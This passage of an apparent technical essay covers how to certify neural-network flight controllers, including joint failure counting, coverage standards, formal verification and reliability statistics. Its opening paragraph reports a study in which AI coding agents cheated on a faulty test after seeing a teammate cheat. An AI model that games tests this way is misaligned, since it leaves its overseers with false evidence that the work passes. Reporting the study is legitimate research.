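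Separately built systems can also become dependent during operation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which was forbidden. Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Agents that see one another's behaviour and learned controllers that train on one another's actions are not independent channels.

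### Measuring joint failures

Before engineers claim credit for diversity among learned controllers in a safety case, they must count how often the controllers fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs cannot establish this rate for three or more controllers. Suppose each pair among three controllers fails together on one input in 1,000. If all three pairs fail on the same input, a majority vote fails once in 1,000. If each pair fails on a different input, the vote fails three times in 1,000. Chen also found that 67 language models all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs.

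Engineers have to count a flight controller's failures with the complete feedback loop running, because each mistake changes the state the controller has to deal with next, whereas a language model can answer each test question afresh. They would need to run the whole voting system from many starting states and count how often the aircraft left the recoverable region. They should report results for extreme conditions separately, because an average over mostly ordinary flying could hide failures the designs share in those conditions.

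Testing whether learned controllers fail independently also requires a standard of correctness that does not share their errors. Knight and Leveson checked their 27 programs against a 28th. The simulator used to train the controllers cannot be that standard, because the controllers may have learned its errors. Some of the evidence must therefore come from flight.

If a million independent simulated flights produced no joint failure, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the joint failure rate under those conditions was below about three in a million. They could not claim a lower figure by multiplying the controllers' individual failure rates, because that assumes the controllers fail independently. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the extremely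 low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

### Pairing a learned controller with a written one

A learned controller and a hand-written one are built by different methods, so they may fail on different inputs. A network might fail under unusual conditions within its training range, while a simple control law might fail at high angles of attack, where its assumptions about the airflow break down. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue for a similar division in engineering software, where learned components propose actions, and written rules and validated physics check them. They reason that a learned model's confidence in its output shares all the model's blind spots. This is a good argument for a different kind of check, but only a count of joint failures could show how differently the model and the check fail in practice.

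The pair would still share sensors, actuators and requirements, and probably the wind-tunnel data behind both designs.

A stronger reason to prefer the mixed pair applies however closely the two controllers' failures are correlated. Two controllers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails alone. If engineers can prove that the written law keeps the aircraft within the recoverable region under stated conditions, the pair has the same guarantee, provided the written law takes over in time. Two learned controllers could offer that guarantee only if engineers could verify one of them equally well.

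## Specifying and verifying a control law, written or learned

When a written controller is paired with a learned one, the written controller provides a guarantee only if engineers have proved something about it. They developed methods for doing so long before anyone considered using neural networks to control aircraft. Some of these methods work just as well on a network, while others give it a perfect score that provides no assurance.

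### How engineers check a written law

Engineers start from written requirements, such as how quickly the nose must recover from a gust. They divide each one into smaller requirements for the sensors, computers, actuators and control law, then check that if every part complies, the whole system does too.

Next they calculate the gain and phase margins, which are how much the loop's gain can change and how much extra phase lag it can tolerate before it becomes unstable. They do this at each point on a grid of speeds, altitudes and loadings, using the aircraft's response to small disturbances. Grauer's 203 flight conditions for the X-59 formed such a grid. The 45-degree phase margin that the X-29 fell short of comes from MIL-F-9490, the American military specification for the flight-control systems of piloted aircraft.

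In failure-mode and effects analysis, engineers trace the consequences of each part's possible failures up to the whole aircraft. Under two civil guidelines, they use such findings to decide how carefully they must check each item. ARP4761 describes the methods of analysis, and ARP4754 explains how to assign each item a design assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if it would have no effect on safety. If an unstable airliner depended on a single controller to stay in the air, that controller would be level A.

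DO-178C, the civil standard for airborne software, specifies what engineers must do at each software level. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace back from the code to find any that no requirement calls for. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

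Suppose a program fades out the pedal command if the airspeed is below 170 knots and the landing gear is up. A test at 150 knots with the gear up runs the fade-out statement. A second test at 200 knots makes the decision false, which satisfies level B. But neither test shows that the gear condition has any effect, so level A requires a third test, at 150 knots with the gear down.

Of these four standards, only MIL-F-9490, whose D revision dates from 1975, existed when Lockheed designed the F-117. The first edition of DO-178 appeared in the early 1980s, when the F-117 was already in or near flight testing, and the level A coverage rule came with a later edition in 1992. ARP4754 and ARP4761 followed in 1996. If the first F-117s had analogue computers, their control law had no code to trace or cover. It is unclear how strictly the Air Force applied MIL-F-9490 to a secret programme, and the X-29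 shows that the standard's margins were negotiable.

### The same checks on a neural network

Closed-loop requirements apply unchanged to a learned controller because they specify how the aircraft should move. The analysis of hardware failures also applies, because a gyro fails in the same ways whether it feeds a written control law or a neural network.

Timing is easier to check for an ordinary neural network than for a conventional program, which may take a longer path through its code for some inputs. The network performs the same arithmetic every time, about 21,000 multiplications if it has three inputs, three layers of 100 units and five outputs. Engineers can therefore set a firm limit on its computing time and compare that limit with the delay the control loop can tolerate, which was 43 milliseconds on the X-29.

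Stability margins still partly apply to a learned controller. If the network is smooth, engineers can calculate the margins at each flight condition from its local gains, but they also rely on those gains changing gently between conditions. The designer of a written law knows the gains change gently because the designer wrote the rule for blending them. For a network, engineers would have to prove a limit on how quickly its response can change, or check the margins at much more closely spaced flight conditions.

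Structural coverage is not a meaningful measure of testing for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. A good network and a dangerous one run the same program, a short loop of multiplications and additions, but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

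Requirements tracing also stops at the weights. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, designers cannot derive lower-level requirements that describe a network and then show that together they satisfy the higher-level requirement. The trained network takes the place of those lower-level requirements. An engineer can confirm that the code multiplies by a weight of 0.0372 without knowing why that value is right. Failure analysis has a similar gap, because a network can respond badly when nothing is broken. The FAA warns that such behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance.

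Regulators propose to fill these gaps with evidence about the training, an approach called learning assurance. Developers first define the conditions in which the network may operate, called its operational design domain. For a network that stabilises an aircraft, these would include speeds, heights, angles of attack, loadings, levels of turbulence and sensor errors. Developers must then use accurate training and test data that cover these conditions without important gaps. They must also show that the network behaves the same after they move it from the training computers to the aircraft's, where the arithmetic may differ slightly.

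These steps would expose careless work, but they could miss an error in the simulator that generated the cases, such as Lockheed's overestimate of yaw stability.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a network can do in service than in training. One textbook bound applies to any network whose weights occupy B bits. If developers train it on n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

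error rate in service ≤ error rate in training + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

B appears because training uses the examples to select the network, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have selected. The network with 21,000 multiplications has about 21,000 weights. With 32 bits per weight and 54,000 examples, the square-root term is about 2.1 at 95 per cent confidence. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the square-root term to one percentage point would take more than two billion examples.

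Sharper bounds exist, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA accepts they are usually too loose for large networks. All such bounds also assume that cases in service resemble those in training. A stabiliser's commands help determine which states it meets next, so a network that starts to make errors may soon reach states that were rare in its training.

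### Proving a property for every input

A test covers one input, while formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. Much of the work on verifying neural networks has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

ACAS Xu's horizontal system considers an intruding aircraft's position and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. It then recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation from a mathematical model of encounters and stored the results in a table. Christensen and colleagues report that the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after a 180-fold reduction, while a recent flight-management computer has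 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less space.

A network only approximates the table, so it could give dangerous advice in a case that nobody tested. One property worth proving is that it never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Engineers express this situation as a range for each input. A program called a solver then searches for any combination of values within those ranges that produces the forbidden advice. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every combination in those ranges.

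Most of these networks consist of rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Write this operation as R. A network with only two units shows how a proof works:

y = R(x) − R(x − 1).

Suppose x lies between 0 and 3, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1, perhaps because 1 is the limit of a control surface's travel. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. R(x) lies between 0 and 3, and R(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2, so the method gives 3 as an upper bound on y. This bound is too high to prove the property, because the method combines the first unit's value at x = 3 with a value of 0 for the second unit, which occurs only when x is 1 or less.

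Splitting the range into two cases proves that the property holds for every x in it. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, both units are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Each unit can double the number of cases. A network with three layers of 100 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most combinations never occur, and good solvers split cases only when necessary. Guy Katz and colleagues used their solver Reluplex to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it suits small networks and limited regions. They also cite a later comparison of tools for collision avoidance, in which no tool could both settle every question and handle larger problems.

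A network could also satisfy all ten properties and still turn an aircraft the wrong way in one of the many encounters they don't cover.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net closes this gap by comparing the network with the entire table. Developers run the trained network on every entry and, wherever its advice is wrong, store the correct advice in a small lookup table. In operation, the program checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination therefore matches the full table at every entry, although a worse network needs a larger lookup table.

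Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. They trained and tested each network on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it does no harm here because the aim is to memorise a finite table, which has no unseen entries.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
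| Entries in the full table | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Both versions would fit in the memory of a current flight-management computer. On a desktop machine, both produce an output in well under a millisecond, and the collision-avoidance system updates its advice only once a second.

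The guarantee covers only the table entries. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, and the program rounds each real encounter to the nearest entry. The original table lookup blended neighbouring entries, so the Safety Net can differ from it between grid points. In 2021 another team built a version that proved agreement over whole boxes of continuous inputs. It checked 304,000 boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at their closest point.

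Size could become a problem again at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion states for each network instead of 54,000. If 0.35 per cent of those states again needed a correction, and each correction took the 13 bytes that the researchers think would be enough, each network would need about 55 megabytes of corrections. Forty networks would need more than 2 gigabytes.

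A stabilising controller is a poor candidate for this method. A Safety Net needs a complete table of correct answers. Collision avoidance has one because its designers calculated it before any training. Someone who had such a table for pitch control would need a network only to save memory. A stabiliser's commands must also vary smoothly, and rounding the angle of attack to one of a few dozen values would make them jump.

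### Proofs that include the aircraft

To prove how an aircraft will move, engineers must include a mathematical model of the aircraft, which they call the plant, because a proof about a network's output for each input doesn't establish the aircraft's motion.

Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward in time. It starts with every state the aircraft might be in, works out every command the network could give, and uses the plant model to calculate where the aircraft could be a moment later. It then repeats this from the new set. If the set never includes an unsafe state, the aircraft is safe for the period the analysis covers.

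The difficulty is keeping the calculated set from growing unnecessarily. The one-variable aircraft model has an instability of 6 per second, and its deviation x is scaled so that the recoverable region ends at x = 1. If a learned controller pushes back at a rate of 9x until it reaches full deflection at x = 2/3, small deviations follow dx/dt = 6x − 9x = −3x, so any range of possible deviations shrinks by about 3 per cent in a hundredth of a second.

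A crude method treats the deviation and the command as unrelated. It pairs the largest deviation with the weakest command, so the range it computes grows by about 15 per cent in each step. After ten steps that range is four times as wide as at the start, although the true range has shrunk by about a quarter. Better tools record which commands go with which states, but some overestimate always remains, and an unstable plant magnifies it.

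Researchers have nevertheless proved closed-loop safety for the simplified collision-avoidance networks. An annual competition for verification tools has also included a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the number needed to describe a rigid aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and rates of rotation. Problems of this kind are feasible largely because the analysis covers only a few seconds from a small set of starting states.

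A certificate is a function of the aircraft's state whose properties guarantee, for all future time, that the aircraft stays safe or, for a Lyapunov function, that it settles down. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives the conditions for one type, the barrier function B. B must be zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. It must also fall more and more slowly as the aircraft approaches the boundary where B is zero, so that the aircraft never crosses it.

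For the one-variable aircraft, suppose a deviation beyond 0.9 is unsafe. A suitable barrier function is B = 0.81 − x². At x = 0.9 the controller is using full deflection, and the deviation changes at a rate of 6 × 0.9 − 6 = −0.6, so the aircraft moves back inside the limit. The same holds at x = −0.9 by symmetry, so a deviation that starts within these limits cannot leave them.

For more complicated systems, a learning program can train the controller and the certificate together. A verifier then searches for a state where the certificate's conditions fail. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and retrains both. The process ends when the verifier finds no such state or time runs out.

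The computation needed to verify a certificate over the whole state space grows exponentially with the number of variables. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a method that checks a grid of points. With 100 values for each variable, a pitch model with two variables needs 10,000 points. A full aircraft model with 12 variables would need 10²⁴, which would take about 32 million years to check at a billion points a second. Cleverer methods need far fewer points, and splitting the aircraft's motion into nearly separate parts helps even more. Henzinger and colleagues suggest checking, during operation, only the states that the aircraft could soon reach.

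A certificate also depends on the plant model. Henzinger and colleagues assume known equations of motion in which the control's effect is proportional to its size. If the real instability of the one-variable aircraft were 7 instead of 6, the deviation at x = 0.9 would change at a rate of 7 × 0.9 − 6 = +0.3, and the aircraft would diverge from a state certified as safe. Engineers can allow for this error by proving safety for every instability from 5 to 7, although the safe limit on x would have to drop below 6/7 (about 0.86). They would still have to justify the upper bound of 7 from measurements.

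### What regulators accept so far

Europe is writing general rules first and will apply them to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal. EASA published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and its first proposed regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments closed in March 2026 and that responses were still to come in September.

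EASA's initial position excludes a learned stabiliser in two ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first reject any learned component at level A or B, and will accept only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known answers before it enters service. Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning instead, in which a network improves by trial and error in a simulator. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft, open for comment until 12 August, that adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

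The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It expects its existing regulations to work for networks that stay fixed in service, because the regulations require only that a system performs its function and that its failures are tolerable. It considers the detailed guidance on software and electronics inadequate for these networks, and regards networks that keep learning in flight as a research topic. The avionics company Collins Aerospace has agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

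A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues still described it as in development in late 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

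None of these routes currently leads to a learned controller for an unstable airliner. Small drones are a more plausible place to start. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for their systems, even those whose failure could lead to loss of control, and it wants to use these drones to gain experience.

### Finding proofs and stating properties

In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If finding the proof were the main obstacle to verifying a learned controller, that obstacle might soon disappear.

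AI provers may help less with an existing network than this suggests. A mathematical theorem usually holds for a reason people can state, but a property of a trained network may hold only because each of a vast number of cases happens to satisfy it, and then there may be no short proof. Better provers should help most when developers train a controller and its certificate together, because developers can then avoid this problem by discarding any controller that is too hard to verify.

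A proof covers only the property and assumptions that engineers wrote down. The control law of the F-117 that crashed in 1982 could have been proven correct, but the proof would have assumed that the pitch input came from the pitch gyro. Engineers could also have proved that the AFTI/F-16 met its specification, but the specification did not cover the rejection of healthy channels, so the proof would not have changed what happened on flight 44. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when they connect to the requirements of the whole system.

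AI can also help write specifications. Zheng and colleagues suggest using language models to extract requirements from documents and look for missing assumptions. People or conventional tools would then have to check that the drafts are consistent, trace back to the system's requirements and fit its observed behaviour.

Whether network size or specification limits verification more depends on the controller. Both are severe problems for a network that picks a landing site from camera images, because it is too large for current solvers and its requirement is undefined. A pitch stabiliser may need only a handful of inputs and a small network, so proofs for it are within reach. Stating correct assumptions about the aircraft, its sensors and the size of the disturbances it will meet is harder than the proof.

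## How much testing is enough, and what has flown

A proof about an aircraft can rest on wrong assumptions. Test flights use the real aircraft, so flight hours are valuable evidence even when nobody is sure the assumptions hold. The number of hours needed depends on how rare failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, a tester can ask how high λ would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

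e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in T hours can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/T, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/T. A single failure during the T hours raises the 95 per cent bound to 4.7/T.

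Civil aviation commonly requires that a system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system that just meets it would still have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

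The F-117 flew 6,905 hours on nearly 1,300 sorties in the 1991 Gulf War, which tested its stealth severely but its flight controls only briefly. Sandboxx's *It took more than stealth* quotes an Air Force white paper that called the F-117's accuracy unmatched in the history of air warfare. If the control system never failed dangerously during the war, those hours support an upper bound of about 4 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours. At that rate, the Air Force could expect to lose three aircraft to control failures in a second campaign of the same length.

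### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined ways to avoid the long tests needed to demonstrate very low failure rates. Their example is a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a 10-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

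Engineers might shorten testing by using a reliability growth model. They test a program, repair each bug they find, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the set, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

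Testers first find the bugs that cause errors most often, so each successive bug tends to take longer to find, and fixing it tends to improve the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip, and the method was not feasible on the computers of 1993.

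With today's computers, 3 billion hours of simulated flight would take about four months if a thousand machines each ran at a thousand times real speed. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that once such testing becomes feasible, other doubts limit what it can prove, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program checking the results is correct. Lockheed's simulator overestimated the F-117's yaw stability, so even 3 billion hours in it would have tested an aircraft more stable in yaw than the real one.

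### Starting from no opinion

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system is likely to keep working, given its record so far. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 1 in 11, and its chance of lasting another billion is one in a million. An observer must see it run for a billion hours without failure before believing that it will more likely than not survive another billion.

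Littlewood and Strigini considered what might justify starting with a favourable opinion instead. Suppose a company's development method has produced n systems and all of them met their reliability targets. With no other information, the chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are. Developers of a learned stabiliser for a crewed aircraft would have few comparable successes to count.

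Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing helps, but not enough to reach one in a billion. As one alternative, they suggested designing the surrounding system so that it does not need such a reliable computer. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. Designing the system this way is harder for an unstable aircraft, which needs some controller at every moment.

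### Replies that use prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini later helped to develop a more hopeful argument. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the possibility that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the probability of that, and let q be the chance that the program fails on any one flight if it does have a fault. The chance of n flights without failure is then

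p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term, the probability p that the software has no faults, does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If reviewers have good reason to set p at 0.99, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of running without failure for the whole life of the fleet. Reviewers learn little about a failure rate by checking requirements and code, but these checks can make them more confident that there are no faults.

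Test flights then guard against the possibility that the software is faulty. An airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas all aircraft of its type may make hundreds of millions of flights. Rushby and colleagues therefore propose claiming only that the first few aircraft will fly safely for six months. If they do, their flights become evidence that a larger fleet will fly safely for the next six months.

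Prior evidence greatly affects how much confidence failure-free flights can justify. After 1,000 of them, an observer who began with no opinion would give the software a 9 per cent chance of completing the next 10,000 without failure. An observer who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that it had no dangerous faults can put that chance at 93 per cent or more, even under the worst assumption about q.

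For written software, confidence in p could come from how often earlier programs developed to the same standard had dangerous faults. A neural network fitted to examples usually keeps some error, so its developers would need another reason to believe that none of its errors is dangerous, such as a certificate covering every state the aircraft might reach. Without such a reason, p has little support, and the developers have to rely on the number of hours tested.

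Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version that does not require a belief in perfection. The assessor states a confidence c that the system meets an ambitious goal g, a failure rate well below the required rate r. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption compatible with that statement, which places all the remaining doubt at a rate only just too high. Each failure-free hour or mile shifts the odds towards the goal, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The amount of testing needed is

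n = ln(19(1 − c)/c) / (r − g).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars, with the goal of being a hundred times safer than the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The table compares their setting with a flight controller that must fail less than once in a billion hours, with the goal of failing a hundred times less often than that.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Car: miles without a death | Flight controller: hours without failure |
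|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 755 million |
| Rule of three, no prior | 275 million | 3.0 billion |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing to a quarter, which could decide whether a car company can afford it. For the flight controller, 755 million hours is as impractical as 3 billion. If the assessor is already 95 per cent confident in the claim, the formula requires no testing, and the safety case then depends mostly on whatever justified that confidence.

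More testing does not always increase confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that test results depend on one another. A long run of successes could then come from a mediocre system tested repeatedly under similar conditions, and under the most cautious assumptions, confidence eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate. For example, a thousand flights in smooth air may be much weaker evidence than the same number in varied weather.

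### When the controller or the conditions change

The rule of three applies only if the failure rate stays constant, but the rate depends on the conditions as well as the controller. Suppose a controller fails once in every 10 hours of severe turbulence and never at any other time. If severe turbulence makes up 0.01 per cent of the test flying, the controller fails once in 100,000 hours. A squadron that meets severe turbulence 1 per cent of the time would have a failure every 1,000 hours with the same controller.

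Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, estimate how much of a system's operating record still counts after a mild change in conditions. In their example, a self-driving car stays in the same city as winter turns to summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free traffic scenarios in winter then replace only about 120 in summer. More winter driving hardly helps, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

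An engineer who alters one gain in a written control law can work out which flight conditions the change affects, but retraining a network may adjust thousands of weights at once, including those that determined its response in conditions where it worked well. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even an ordinary repair to a program can make it worse by an unlimited amount, and that only a long run without failure shows that it has not.

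Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much testing a new version of a car needs. Suppose the first version has driven the 69 million miles needed in the most favourable row of the table. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original needed, because the original had the benefit of 90 per cent confidence in its design goal, whereas the new version has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than the old one.

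Developers can still use part of an old record if they kept enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For a flight controller, a useful log would record at least the software version, the flight condition and how close the aircraft came to the edge of the recoverable region.

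### Controllers that adapt in flight

Aircraft flew with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during flight, long before anyone flew a deep neural network. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, traces the idea to the early 1950s, when autopilot designers found that one fixed set of gains was not enough for a wide range of altitudes and speeds. Engineers write the rule for adjusting the gains, but they do not know in advance exactly which control law the aircraft will be using at a given moment.

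The third of the three X-15s, American rocket planes that flew to the edge of space, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. It raised its gains until it detected the beginnings of an oscillation, then lowered them slightly. This kept the response as strong as possible while the air changed from dense to almost nothing. The system worked in all three axes, through the control surfaces and the small thrusters that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work.

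On 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight, the aircraft went into a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA review. An electrical disturbance and an unnoticed drift in heading had preceded the spin, so the adaptive system was not the only cause. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft then began to oscillate in pitch. As it fell into thicker air, its control surfaces became more powerful, and the system should have reduced its gains. It kept them high, the oscillation continued, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

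The 64 earlier flights could have supported only the claim that fewer than about 5 per cent of flights would end this way. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, used the X-15 as a test case because the crash had exposed the lack of any stability guarantee in early adaptive control. The wider record from that period is also thin. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, note that all the adaptive systems NASA's Flight Research Center had evaluated in flight were experimental or prototypes, and that nobody had seriously tried to optimise their performance.

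Researchers began using neural networks in this work in the 1990s. In December 1998, Boeing and the Air Force flew the X-36 twice with a neural network. The X-36 was a small, tailless aircraft that was unstable in pitch and yaw. The network corrected the output of a conventional control law to compensate for simulated damage to the control surfaces. The X-36 is probably the closest of these aircraft to the F-117 in shape and stability, but it was piloted remotely.

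NASA's F-15 programme did have a pilot. The first version of its Intelligent Flight Control System used a network trained on the ground to estimate the aircraft's aerodynamic properties. The second, flown in the 2000s, used a network that kept learning in the air and added corrections to the commands of a conventional control law. To test it, NASA simulated a jammed tail surface while pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. The network generally improved the pitch response but also introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. The pilot could switch off the experiment and return to the aircraft's normal control system.

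NASA later flew simpler adaptive controllers on a full-size F-18. According to test pilot James Less, the aircraft had a research flight-control computer as well as the production one, so the standard control laws remained available.

### AI pilots on unstable fighters

In the best-known recent flights, learned systems had a different job. They decided how hard to turn and where to point the aircraft, while the existing flight-control system moved the surfaces and kept the aircraft stable. These flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose computers can imitate other aircraft. AI agents trained largely by reinforcement learning flew it for more than 17 hours in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were on board the X-62A throughout.

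Between those dates, the programme made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. If all 21 flights had used the same software and none had had a dangerous failure, they would support an upper bound of about one dangerous failure in seven flights. Because the software changed so often, they support only a weaker bound. The team could reasonably accept this because the part that stabilised the aircraft did not depend on the agents. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes later flights in which the same aircraft carried a safety filter that supervised a human pilot.

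Saab and the German company Helsing used a similar division on the Gripen E, whose design separates flight-critical software from the software for tactics and sensors. Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, operated on the tactical side. In three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, it manoeuvred the fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

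Both fighters have airframes that need artificial stability, and a conventional control law supplied it on both. None of these programmes relied on a learned controller alone to stabilise a crewed, unstable aircraft. The F-15's network came closest because it acted inside the stabilising loop, but it only supplemented the conventional law.

### Learned controllers working alone

Learned controllers have had more authority on vehicles with nobody on board. On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned the small satellite InnoCube to a commanded attitude by controlling its reaction wheels, which turn a satellite one way by spinning faster the other way. Researchers at the University of Würzburg had trained the network in simulation and uploaded it. The first test lasted nine minutes. By the rule of three, nine minutes without failure supports an upper bound of 20 failures per hour. Such a weak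 bound was acceptable because a satellite that points the wrong way stays in orbit, and its operators can usually switch to another controller and try again.

Racing drones tolerate controller errors less well, because a quadcopter has little natural tendency to stay level and needs constant correction. The University of Zurich's Swift, a drone trained by reinforcement learning, won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots in 2022. Its network set the total thrust and the rates of rotation, and a conventional controller computed the motor commands to achieve them. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi using a network that commanded the motors directly.

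A tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnets, has an even faster instability. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable, so a small drift up or down grows unless the magnets push it back. In work published in 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network in simulation and ran it on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then the network took over and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

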